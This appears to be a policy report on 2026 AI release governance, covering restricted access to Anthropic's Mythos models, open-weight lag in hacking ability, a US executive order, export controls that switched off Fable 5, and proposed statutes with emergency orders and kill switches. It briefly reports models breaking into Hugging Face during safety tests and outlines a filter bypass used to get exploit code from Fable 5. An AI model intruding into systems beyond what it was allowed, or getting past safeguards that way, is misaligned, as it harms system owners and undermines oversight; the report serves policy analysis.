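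In early June, Anthropic wrote that it lacked safeguards strong enough for general release of Mythos-level abilities and knew of no other developer that had them. It released Fable 5 a week later. Perhaps the cautious filters were enough for that model, and the newer ones need more. But Anthropic sets the standard and decides whether it has met it, so nobody outside the company can rule that the pause came too late or ends too soon.

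The pause is still good evidence that the company will give up revenue when its filters fall short. Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that such examples put pressure on other companies, partly because job candidates tell the firms they turned down why they preferred Anthropic. This pressure could influence another American company that recruits from the same pool, but it is less likely to influence a Chinese developer about to publish its weights.

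### How long a restriction lasts

None of these controls works on an open-weight model, because anyone can run it without an account that the developer could check or suspend. Restricting a closed model therefore limits access to a capability only until an open-weight model has it too.

| Estimate | What it measures | Best open model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Sebastian Raschka, December 2026** | General ability | Kimi K3.1 Pro | About three months |
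| **Epoch AI, October 2026** | Hacking | GLM-5.3 | Six to seven months |

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures an open model's lag by finding the first publicly available closed model that scored at least as high on a general index. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, scored 337. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 64 days before Kimi's weights came out on 4 November. By 3 December the lag had grown to 93 days, because 29 more days had passed without a better open model. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

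In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, written for Epoch AI, Barry measured only hacking, before Kimi's weights were public. Both differences could help explain the longer lag. Barry's figure is more relevant to a restriction on hacking tools. Raschka also measures the lag from when a closed model becomes publicly available, whereas a restriction starts earlier, when only selected users have the model.

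AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the two models did about equally well on three new simulated networks, and that Kimi was the first open-weight model to reach that level. Kimi's weights became public 148 days after Anthropic gave its partners Mythos 5 on 9 June, so restricting Mythos 5 kept this level of hacking ability out of open-weight models for about five months. If Mythos 5 is at least as good at hacking as Mythos Preview, the April restriction kept Mythos Preview's level of ability out of open-weight models for at most 211 days, or about seven months.

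Four to seven months is therefore a reasonable estimate of how far open models lag in hacking, and it matches the gap AISI measured in July. If the same lag applies to GPT-6 Astra, which went on sale on 3 September, an open model will match its hacking ability between January and April 2027. It could happen earlier or later, because Astra was an unusually large jump and neither Kimi nor Mythos 5 completed AISI's hardest range.

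A restriction can also fail sooner if someone steals the weights or defeats the filters on the public version, or if another developer releases a similar model with weaker safeguards. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have Mythos-class models within 6 to 12 months, and OpenAI already had one by some benchmarks.

### What defenders can do with the time

By June, Anthropic's partners had found more than 10,000 flaws they rated high or critical in severity. Finding flaws had become easier than dealing with them, since someone still has to confirm each one, tell the software's maintainers, write a fix and get users to install it. Partners use the model to write fixes and to check new code before release. It can also help them rewrite old programs in languages that prevent common memory errors. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*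 announced $35 million in credits for organisations that help open-source maintainers with such work.

When a software maker publishes a fix, the changed code shows attackers where the flaw was, and users stay exposed until they receive the update. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 turned Firefox fixes that were public but not yet shipped into working attacks on six releases, for roughly $1,000 each. An attack needed only one click from the victim. Software makers can use the months of restricted access to shorten the delay between publishing a fix and shipping it, for example by doing both at once. A shorter delay will still help after the restriction ends.

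Defenders admitted earlier get more time. The first Glasswing partners had about 30 weeks with a Mythos model before Kimi's weights came out. The organisations that joined in June had 22 weeks. An independent researcher who applied on the day the new tiers opened in October had 29 days at most. Weaker Claude models could already help with some of the work, however.

In October there was also a rush of critical flaw disclosures, which some people called "Black October". Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, notes that incident responders were reportedly strained, and thinks this "seems like the system working". That is plausible, since defenders can fix the flaws they disclose. But overstretched teams fix flaws more slowly, which shortens the lead that the restriction gave them.

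### Private companies choosing whom to protect

Axios called Anthropic and OpenAI "kingmakers" because their decisions about who gets access can shape the security industry. Organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks had it from the first day, eight weeks before any competing security firm that joined in June. Restricted access also lets the AI companies earn money from models they consider too dangerous to sell freely, which gives them a reason to favour it.

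The usual defense of restricting access is that open access would have been worse. In *Claude Mythos*, Zvi Mowshowitz argued that giving the model to anyone with a credit card would have handed attackers unknown flaws in essentially all software. He also noted that Anthropic could in theory have used those flaws itself, so the public had to trust the company's restraint as well as its choice of partners.

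A fix to shared software also protects people who never had access to the model. Everyone who installs the OpenBSD update is safe from that 27-year-old flaw, including the partners' competitors and users in countries where nobody was given access. This is a strong argument for giving software maintainers access first. Such fixes do much less for a hospital whose weak point is its own network. In AISI's Zero Energy test, the Astra models got past the outer machine because of a mistake in the network's configuration, which no software update from a Glasswing partner would have corrected.

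The benefit to others also doesn't settle who should choose. In April Anthropic suggested that an independent body of companies and public agencies might be best placed to do this work in the medium term. Eight months later the company still decides whom to admit, and the US government is the only outside participant mentioned in its rules.

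## The US government's review of new models, June to October 2026

The US government became involved in release decisions in the spring of 2026, and officials disagreed from the start about how much power they wanted. Mythos Preview's hacking abilities had worried the White House. By early May it was weighing an executive order that would give the government a formal role in vetting all new models before sale, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026). One idea was an "FDA for AI", named after the agency that approves drugs, which suggests developers would have needed approval before a launch. Some officials wanted only early access to new models, without the power to block them. A White House official called talk of an order "speculation", according to Tom's Hardware's *White House reportedly considers mandatory government vetting of AI models before release*.

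A draft of the order, which the White House withdrew on 21 May, called for developers to provide up to 90 days of access to new models. That summer, OpenAI began selling Astra, the successor to GPT-5.6, 69 days after the first limited preview of GPT-5.6, so a full 90-day review of one model could have ended after the next was already on sale.

President Trump signed a milder version on 2 June, with 30 days instead of 90. Even this was a sharp change in policy for an administration that had revoked Biden's reporting rules in January 2025 and announced four months later that it would drop a Biden-era plan to control exports of model weights.

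### What Executive Order 14409 provides

Much of the order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), concerns defence against hackers. Section 2 gives officials 30 days to help state and local authorities, rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including the most capable models where appropriate. Few of these organisations could have met Project Glasswing's selection criterion. The Treasury must also set up a clearinghouse, which companies may join, to find and check software flaws and coordinate fixes.

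Section 3 of the executive order gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity agency CISA 60 days to set up a review of new models. Under section 3(a), they must develop a classified benchmark of hacking ability and a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director makes "such a determination" after consulting White House advisers and CISA. On a strict reading, the director sets the threshold, but Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) takes the phrase to mean that the NSA decides which models meet it. Both jobs are necessary, and the order gives neither to anyone else. The Commerce Department, which houses CAISI, has only a consulting role.

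The benchmark measures only hacking, so a model that could design a pathogen but was poor at hacking would not be a covered frontier model.

Section 3(b) calls for a voluntary framework that lets developers ask the government whether a model under development is covered, and give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days. Developers can also work with the government to choose "trusted partners", organisations that get the model early to protect important systems.

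The order's 30 days come before the developer releases the model to "other trusted partners", though news reports usually describe them as coming before public release. If a developer handed over a model on 1 March, its partners could have it by 31 March, but the order does not limit how long the public might then wait. The argument over GPT-5.6 was about this second wait.

Section 3(c) states that nothing in the section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Officials therefore cannot cite section 3 as authority to require a licence, but they can still use powers that Congress has granted in other laws. A developer could not sue to enforce section 3(c), because section 5(c) rules out any enforceable rights under the order. Section 3 does not specify what the government may do if it finds a model too dangerous but the developer still wants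 to release it.

### The shutdown of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 a week after Trump signed the order. Researchers at Amazon then found a way around Fable's filters. With the right prompts, the model identified several software flaws and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. The government learned of the researchers' report.

On 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic by letter that it would need a licence before any foreign national could use either model, including those in the United States and Anthropic's own employees. Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties, according to News Times (2026), which cites a copy of the letter that Bloomberg saw. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

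Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) objected that the government had given the company only verbal evidence of the problem. The technique, as Anthropic understood it, amounted to asking the model to read a particular program and fix its flaws. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later reported that several weaker models could find the same flaws, and that every model the company tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration of an attack.

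If those tests are right, the demonstration gave attackers nothing new. The tests are weaker evidence about what else the technique might have enabled, and they come from the company that most wanted the models back on sale. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports the administration's version, in which Amazon raised concerns and Anthropic failed to respond seriously.

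Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce bureau responsible for export controls, defended the decision before a House committee in July. He said it "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks (S&P Global, 2026). When asked who had done the evaluation, he named CAISI. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested both the old safeguards and their replacements and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. Both accounts could be true, since very strong safeguards might still be too weak for this model, but an outsider would need to see CAISI's assessment to judge.

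The two sides also had no common scale for how serious a bypass is. Anthropic has since begun drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score a bypass on four points:

- how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools
- how many kinds of attack it works for
- how much effort it takes to turn into a real attack
- how easily other people could find it

By Anthropic's account, the Amazon technique would score low on the first point. A shared scale would be useful in other cases too. Amazon develops its own AI models, so in this case one developer's test of another's product led a government to stop that product. Competitors who check each other's models could be a valuable part of a coordination layer, but they have a motive to exaggerate what they find. The company whose model is tested needs a way to respond before the government acts.

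### Whether using a model counts as an export

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which privately notifies one company that it now needs a licence for certain exports. Commerce has often used such letters to stop sales of chips or chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese customers. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* calls the breadth of this one unprecedented because it covered every foreign national in the world.

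Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the letter's two legal grounds. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets Commerce place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. A separate regulation lets Commerce require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia.

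Either ground supports the letter only if Commerce can show that a model is something these laws control. The laws define technology as information needed to develop, produce or use some other item, and Lutnick did not name that item. Commerce had also never treated a model itself, as opposed to its weights or source code, as controlled technology.

Commerce also has to show that using a model over the internet counts as exporting it. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, its own export bureau said that remote access to software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. A bill before Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would give the bureau power over remote access, which suggests that the sponsors think the bureau lacks that power now.

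Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines this question in more detail. Fable users send prompts and receive answers, but they never see the weights or the code. The government would probably reply that a rival can extract a model's abilities through distillation, by asking it a huge number of questions and training its own model on the answers. Anthropic itself has complained that Chinese companies do this. But the export rules treat compiled software more leniently than source code, even though a skilled engineer can laboriously reconstruct source code from compiled software. It is hard to see why the possibility of slow extraction should count for a chatbot and not for compiled software.

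The regulation on military intelligence applies to listed countries, but the letter also covered Canadians and Germans. Mayer Brown concedes that the models' reported offensive abilities gave Commerce some factual basis for its worry about foreign spies.

Commerce's position is therefore weak for an ordinary user in Toronto but stronger for a foreign employee who handles the weights, because sharing weights probably counts as transferring technology. A customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, arguing among other things that Commerce had exceeded its authority. Commerce lifted the controls a week later, so the court probably had little left to block.

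The legal doubts gave Anthropic little protection. A company that faces criminal penalties will usually obey first and argue afterwards, as Anthropic did.

### The terms for switching them back on

Commerce eased the controls in two steps. On 26 June Lutnick let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to its own foreign employees and to a list of approved organisations, including their foreign employees. He kept the right to change the list "at any time". The rule for Fable 5 did not change, so for four days selected users could use Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, while nobody could use Fable 5, the filtered version. This makes sense if the aim was to control who used the models' abilities, because the government had a list of Mythos 5's users and could not have had one for a public product.

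On 30 June Lutnick removed the licence requirement for both models, and Anthropic restored access the next day. By then it had trained a new filter that blocked the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases. The filter also interrupts more of ordinary users' harmless programming work.

The second letter came with obligations for Anthropic. *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Baran, 2026) reports that the company had agreed to look for and report security risks, disclose malicious use of the two models, and work with the government on how it releases current and future models. Commerce can bring the controls back if Anthropic fails to do this or if circumstances change.

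A dispute about one bypass also led Anthropic to promise government testers earlier access to future models that materially advance abilities relevant to national security, along with staff and computing power to help test them.

### GPT-5.6 and its twenty approved customers

Two White House offices for cybersecurity and science policy asked OpenAI to limit the launch of GPT-5.6 after the company had been showing the model to the government for about a month. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its release.

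OpenAI agreed, and on 26 June, the day of Lutnick's first concession to Anthropic, it opened GPT-5.6 to about 20 companies the government had approved. OpenAI executives told WIRED that they sent the government a list of customers and received feedback, and that they could not share details of how the White House made its choices (*OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here's Why You Can't Use Them*).

OpenAI described its cooperation as part of its "ongoing engagement" with the government, but its chief executive, Sam Altman, began a post about the limited launch with "Bad news". The company called the preview a short-term step towards a repeatable process and told reporters that such reviews were not sustainable.

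The White House cleared a wider launch in early July after technical testing and talks with OpenAI executives, according to *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay* (Holmberg, 2026). OpenAI scheduled the launch for 9 July, 13 days after the preview began. That is a short delay for a model with serious hacking abilities, and some of it may have been useful because OpenAI kept testing during the preview. But outsiders could not tell which test result would have kept the model restricted, or for how long.

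### A rulebook that companies could read but not copy

On 3 August a White House official announced that the voluntary framework was complete. The next day staff presented it to companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia. The companies had seen an earlier draft and sent back changes, but they could not scan or photograph the final document at the meeting. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of 9 September reported that they were relying essentially on memory.

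What the public knows of the contents therefore comes from people who spoke to reporters. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of 4 August gives the most detail:

- A covered frontier model is closed-source, has state-of-the-art capabilities and poses national security risks. Neither "state-of-the-art" nor "national security risk" has a clear definition.
- Companies should submit models that are as close to public release as possible.
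- During the review of up to 30 days, the model stays in a high-security environment, the company keeps detailed logs of who uses it, and employees have limited access.
- Officials from several parts of the administration carry out the review.

One source told Axios that the government in effect expects companies to know a frontier model when they are building one. That might work for the three or four leading companies, but a company just behind them has to guess whether it should come forward.

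The limits on staff access are the most interesting part because they concern what a developer does with a model before anyone outside has it. But they may come too late to have much effect. A 30-day review ending when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview would have started on 8 March, 12 days after staff got the model.

The framework contains no process for companies to report incidents publicly. OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had broken into Hugging Face, and within weeks Meta and Anthropic reported breaches during their own safety tests. Without a reporting process, the reviewers might never hear of incidents that happen before a model reaches them.

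Administration officials had told companies they would hold a public event about the framework in August, according to Semafor. The framework was still secret in September. According to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), it was still unsettled on 13 October which models the framework covers, who has access to it, and whether it stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments. The White House has not published the framework since, as far as is publicly known.

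UK AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra before its launch in November, so the framework did not prevent all pre-release testing by foreign governments. However, OpenAI may have needed the US government's permission, or the framework may make an exception for Britain.

The secrecy also makes ordinary delays harder to interpret. In late September, OpenAI pulled the release of GPT-6.1 after security worries (Hale, 2026, *OpenAI pulls new AI model release following widespread security worries*). When a company holds back a model, outsiders may now wonder whether the government asked it to, and they have no published procedure to check against.

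### Whether this is licensing

Adam Conner argues that the United States now has a de facto licensing system, most fully in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* and again in an October article for Lawfare. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, which favours free markets, similarly described the framework to Semafor as a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime". Their agreement carries some weight because Thierer and the liberal Center for American Progress would probably disagree about most other regulation.

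The order requires no developer to submit a model, sets no penalty for not participating, and expressly disclaims licensing. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* describes the order's cybersecurity provisions as stopping short of formal licensing or preclearance.

The events of June support them better. Commerce did require licences for two models, backed by criminal penalties, though only after their release. In a post quoted by GovConWire, Lutnick wrote that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5. OpenAI then dropped its planned open launch at the government's request and waited for clearance.

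Kessler went further in July, when a congressman asked him whether the government could compel the next developer to come forward. He replied that his bureau had "tools at our disposal" to restrict a model's spread, and that any company thinking of avoiding the order's process now knew about them. His answer suggests that the programme was not purely voluntary.

A developer might weigh that threat roughly as follows. Submitting a model delays it by up to 30 days. Suppose that skipping the review leads to a shutdown with probability q, and that the shutdown lasts 18 days, as Fable's roughly did. If a day of shutdown costs no more than a day of delay, skipping is always cheaper, because 18q is less than 30 whatever q is. But a shutdown hits customers who already depend on the product. If each day of it costs five times as much as a day of delay, submitting is cheaper once

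18 × 5 × q > 30, which means q > 1/3.

These numbers are made up, apart from the 18 and the 30, and they make skipping the review look more attractive than it would be. A review can overlap with other launch preparations, and on 12 June nobody at Anthropic knew that the shutdown would end in 18 days. So the government could get most of the effect of a licence from a threat it carried out only some of the time.

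The evidence does not yet show a settled licensing system. Both cases came before the framework was finished, one of them was a request, and both ended within three weeks. If a developer declined the review and launched anyway, and the government allowed it, the framework would be as voluntary in practice as it is on paper. No leading American developer is publicly known to have tried this. OpenAI and Anthropic may be cooperating because they think the review is sensible or because they want to avoid a repeat of what happened in June, and outsiders cannot tell which.

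### The administration's reasons

The administration has a respectable case. Models with unusual hacking abilities were appearing every few months, Congress had passed no law about their release, and Commerce used the powers it had. Anthropic's filters were tighter after the shutdown. Even Conner accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and another administration might have done the same. Anthropic thinks the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but through a fair and transparent process that Congress has written into law.

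Kessler also defended the speed and privacy of the decision. Ordinary export licence applications go through the State, Defense and Energy departments, but an "is informed" letter does not need their formal agreement. He saw no reason to think that more regulation would mean more national security. Speed matters if a model on public sale is helping attackers, though it mattered less here if Anthropic is right that older models could do the same things.

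Keeping the benchmark itself secret makes sense because a published test can end up in training data and attackers can use published results to find weaknesses. These risks do not apply to the rest of the framework, so the White House could publish who reviews a model, how long they may take and how a company can object.

### Too weak and too strong

Some critics think the order does too little because it is voluntary. Industry sources told Semafor that companies left out of the August meeting might not opt in because they know too little about the process. The order focuses on hacking and leaves out biological weapons and models that act against their instructions. Americans for Responsible Innovation complained that the framework is supposed to keep companies from endangering the public, and that "if only tech companies know what's in the rulebook, it doesn't work" (Nolan 2026, *Washington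 is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*).

Others think the administration has taken a power that Congress never gave it. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, objected that the government increasingly makes major policy through private letters to individual companies, without transparent rules that apply equally to everyone.

These criticisms are more compatible than they seem. The order cannot compel companies on its own, so it depends on the threat of export controls, which rests on a doubtful reading of export law. The arrangement puts strong pressure on a company that wants good relations with Washington, but one willing to fight in court for a year might be able to resist it.

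Secret criteria also make favouritism easier. Conner imagines the government naming the Republican National Committee as a trusted partner before an election but not the Democratic National Committee, or restricting one company's model while letting a competitor backed by the president's family release its own. Nothing in the published order would prevent either case.

The worry about unequal treatment is more concrete for Anthropic, which the Pentagon had designated a supply-chain risk earlier in the year. The government sent Anthropic an order with penalties but sent OpenAI a request. This could be because Anthropic's Fable was already on sale and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 was not. Without published rules, people can't check whether the government treats similar cases alike, so even a fair decision looks suspect.

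Smaller developers have a different complaint. In *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, Stan (2026) describes a coalition of groups from the left and right that wants the framework published, and notes that the August preview largely left out open-source developers. If customers start to prefer models the government has reviewed, companies that cannot get a review will lose sales however safe their models are.

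### Who the review reaches

The arrangements of 2026 answer the basic questions about a release decision in three different ways:

| | Order and framework | Export controls on Anthropic | Limited launch of GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who tests** | Officials from several agencies, using a classified benchmark | CAISI, according to Kessler | OpenAI and the government |
| **Who decides** | The NSA's director on what is covered, the developer on release | The Commerce Secretary | OpenAI, after a request and then clearance from the White House |
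| **What follows a refusal** | Nothing in the order | Civil and criminal penalties for giving access without a licence | No stated penalty |
| **Who is bound** | Nobody formally | Anthropic | OpenAI, by its own agreement |

The "refusal" in the table can be by the government or by a developer. If the government refuses, the developer has no appeal under the order and would have to challenge Commerce in court. A developer that refuses to take part breaks no rule, but must still consider Kessler's warning.

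The framework's largest gap is that it leaves out open-weight models and expressly does not restrict them once they are public. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution pointed out in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) that the best open models and the best Chinese models are largely the same. An American company with a closed model may therefore wait for a review while a Chinese competitor publishes its weights. In terms of the two-developer race described earlier, Washington can use the framework to persuade only one developer to slow down.

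The exemption for open models has some logic. The government cannot recall a model's weights once they are published, and export rules make an exception for software that is already widely available, though a review before release could still delay an American company that publishes its weights. The exemption may also help smaller American companies catch up. Officials told the industry in August that they were considering extending the framework to open models, according to Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*. Even then, a voluntary review would cover Chinese models only if their developers chose to submit them to the NSA.

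The Commerce Department put Mythos 5 under export controls in June. Kimi K3.1 Pro, the Chinese open-weight model that roughly matches Mythos 5 at hacking, would be exempt from the framework even if an American company had made it.

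## Proposals for a statutory regulator, June to November 2026

OpenAI published a plan for federal AI regulation on 2 June 2026. Anthropic published a rather different one on 10 June, two days before the Commerce Department's letter led Anthropic to switch off Fable 5 and Mythos 5. In July, members of the House of Representatives introduced two bills. All of these proposals would create legal duties, whereas Executive Order 14409 relies on companies' consent. They differ on whether the government should be able to stop a release and what it would have to prove first.

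### Anthropic's case for a power to block

In 2023 and 2024, Anthropic expected AI to become dangerous but did not know how. Amodei writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that detailed rules at that time might have created pointless paperwork and missed the real risks. The company therefore supported disclosure laws such as California's, which could supply evidence for better rules later. Mythos Preview's hacking abilities convinced Amodei that this evidence now existed. He now wants mandatory third-party testing, as in aviation, and wants the government to be able to block or reverse a release.

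Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) proposes legislation for developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ FLOP and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. These developers would have to test their models for four kinds of risk: biological weapons, hacking, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. They would also have to publish an overall risk report at least every six months. An outside evaluator with no financial interest in the company would read the unredacted report, examine the company's best models and publish any disagreement about the level of risk.

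Anthropic is less definite about who should stop a dangerous model, and it offers Congress a set of options. A government agency could act when it finds one of four violations:

- The developer has not completed or published a required report or evaluation.
- The evaluator was unqualified or had a conflict of interest.
- The evaluator did not get enough time or access.
- The developer's own assessment or the evaluator's found a significant risk of catastrophe despite the safeguards.

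The agency could then seek fines or a ban on releasing further models until the developer fixes the problem. In extreme cases, it could seek limits on models already in use. Congress could require the agency to go to court for each of these remedies, with a fast track or temporary measures if a catastrophe is imminent. Congress could also forbid the agency to act on its own view of the risk.

That last option would make the evaluator very powerful. The government could have shut down Fable 5 over weak filters only if Anthropic or its evaluator had found them too weak. The opinion of the government's own testers would not have been enough. This would protect companies from a hostile administration, but if the evaluator missed a dangerous ability that the NSA had found with its classified benchmark, the agency would have no grounds to act.

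Anthropic's framework is also less strict than the comparison with aviation suggests. It would require regular outside reviews, but a developer could launch a model without waiting for one. OpenAI launched three major models between July and November, so several could reach the public between six-monthly reports.

### What 10²⁵ FLOP would cover

A common estimate of training compute is

C ≈ 6 × N × D,

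where N is the number of parameters (the weights) and D is the number of tokens in the training data. For each token, the computer does about two calculations per parameter to make a prediction, and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters.

Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens takes 6 × 10¹¹ × 2 × 10¹³ = 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is above Anthropic's threshold. A model with 20 billion parameters trained on the same data takes 2.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP and falls below it. With that much data, a model reaches the threshold at about 83 billion parameters.

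The estimate covers the initial training run, but developers then train a model further, for example by rewarding it for solving problems. The smaller model could receive another three times its original training and still be just under the threshold. If a law did not count later training, developers could do any amount of it without the model crossing the threshold. Anthropic's short definition leaves unclear whether later training counts.

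Distillation is another gap. Training the 20-billion-parameter model on two trillion tokens of a stronger model's answers takes 2.4 × 10²³ FLOP, about a fortieth of the threshold. The compute that went into the stronger model doesn't count towards the total. Many large models use only some of their parameters for each token. A trillion-parameter model that uses 50 billion per token would take 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train on the same 20 trillion tokens, so it would also fall below the threshold.

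Anthropic acknowledges that dangerous models may need less compute in future and suggests that a capability threshold might then make sense. It proposes that the agency review the criteria every year. The financial tests exempt start-ups, which addresses one old objection to licensing, but they also exempt a small company that takes a strong open-weight model and removes its safeguards.

### OpenAI's test without a veto

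OpenAI's blueprint would require a government test before a model's release but would not let the tester block the release. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) annotates each provision of the blueprint for the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank. OpenAI wants Congress to build a federal law from the common parts of the California, New York and Illinois laws and then pre-empt the states, an approach it calls "reverse federalism". CAISI would evaluate frontier models and develop ways to measure recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of better AI. If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway.

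Large developers would also hire an independent auditor every year. They would remain liable for severe harms, with no general exemption for companies that follow the rules. Liability could be a strong deterrent, but OpenAI devotes only one principle to it, and court cases begin after the harm has occurred.

This plan would have guaranteed CAISI a chance to test GPT-6 Astra before 3 September, but OpenAI could still have launched the model if CAISI had found its safeguards inadequate.

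Khan's main criticism is that Congress can override state laws as soon as a bill takes effect, but building the tests, the auditors and the rest of the federal system could take years. In the meantime, people might have the protection of neither. For example, four years after a 2022 law on reporting cyber incidents, officials still had not settled which incidents companies must report. OpenAI's blueprint also never defines "severe risk", although its rules on evaluation, whistleblowers and liability depend on the term.

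The redactions are another weak point, because a developer would write its own safety framework, report on it and decide what to remove from the public version. The auditor would check whether the developer followed the framework, but not whether the report was complete. Khan suggests filing a full version with a regulator.

She also questions the plan to create an industry of private assessors, because with only about five frontier labs, a government team might be faster and more independent. Her argument is persuasive for frontier labs, for the same reason that Hadfield and Clark doubted that two or three developers could support a market of private regulators. But CAISI would need many more people to test models well by a deadline.

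Some of this criticism applies to Anthropic too. Anthropic concedes in its framework that there is not yet a mature group of independent evaluators. Khan notes that nobody has an accepted way to measure loss of control or recursive self-improvement, but Anthropic would require tests for loss of control and automated research. Amodei's reason for waiting in 2023 was that nobody knew how best to test for the dangers, and that is still true of those two.

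### The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders

Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act in July. Their bill would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security and increase a developer's duties with its size. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes three tiers:

| Developer | Revenue and AI spending over the past 36 months | Added duties |
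|---|---|---|
| **Frontier** | Any | Publish a report on each new frontier model and report serious incidents |
| **Large** | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Publish and follow a safety framework, register, and have a yearly audit |
| **Very large** | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development | Hire a licensed verification organisation |

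The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. By Epoch AI's May estimates, only three known models had passed that level, while about eighteen had passed Anthropic's threshold. The Act counts fine-tuning and other later training towards the total, which closes one of the gaps above. But it lets the Under Secretary raise the threshold and not lower it, so covering smaller training runs that produce dangerous abilities would take a new law.

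The verification organisation would judge whether the developer reduces catastrophic risk to an acceptable level, which the bill defines as one where the model's expected benefits outweigh the risk. For example, a model with $100 billion in expected benefits and a 1% chance of causing a $2 trillion disaster could pass, because the expected loss is only $20 billion. Most people would probably also want to know who would benefit and who would be harmed.

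The bill does give verifiers a good reason to be strict, since a lenient one might please its customer for a year or two and then lose its business. A verifier loses its licence if models it has checked turn out to be not safe enough, unless it had identified the problem and recommended a fix that the developer failed to make.

If a danger is urgent, the process would work like this:

1. A verifier that finds an imminent catastrophic risk must tell the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours.
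2. The Secretary can issue a provisional order that restricts a model's development, internal use or release. The developer first gets notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless there is no time. The order expires after 45 days.
3. A final order requires a written finding of imminent catastrophic risk. It lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it only with a fresh finding.
4. The developer can demand a quick administrative hearing, where the Secretary has to justify the order. It can then go to the federal district court in Washington and, after that, the appeals court.
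5. The Secretary must lift the order once the developer meets its conditions or the risk has passed.

Breaking an order could cost up to $10 million per violation per day, and a deliberate breach would be a crime. The bill defines catastrophic risk much as California's SB 53 does, with the same thresholds of 50 deaths or serious injuries and $1 billion in damage.

The power over internal use is important because it covers unreleased models, such as one of the two that broke into Hugging Face.

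The bill might not have prevented the Fable shutdown, which lasted 18 days, well within the time limit of a single provisional order. But Anthropic would have received written reasons, conditions for lifting the order and a hearing. These emergency orders would also become the only way for a federal official to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. This might not end improvised export controls, because a future Secretary could rely on export law and national security, as Lutnick's letter did, and argue that the limit did not apply.

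### A kill switch and the Senate's ideas

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, proposed a narrower power. Their *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would amend the Homeland Security Act to require certain developers to be able to shut down their systems. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order a slowdown or shutdown after consulting the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence, according to *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, 2026).

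TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* gives two of the triggers: loss of control, and unintended conduct that causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in damage. Those thresholds are much lower than the FRONTIER Act's, but they apply to harm that has already happened, whereas the FRONTIER Act lets the Commerce Secretary act on a risk.

The loss-of-control trigger could be very broad. Rozen (2026), in *AI ‘kill switch’ bill floated by US House lawmakers*, describes it as a model taking a risky action that its developer did not intend. The Hugging Face break-in would seem to qualify, even though nobody is known to have been hurt. But *Kill switches for most powerful AI models proposed by Bipartisan bill*, from Tom's Hardware, describes a power over deployed models that cause catastrophic harm, which might exclude both the break-in and the unreleased model. The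 government and OpenAI would probably argue over this.

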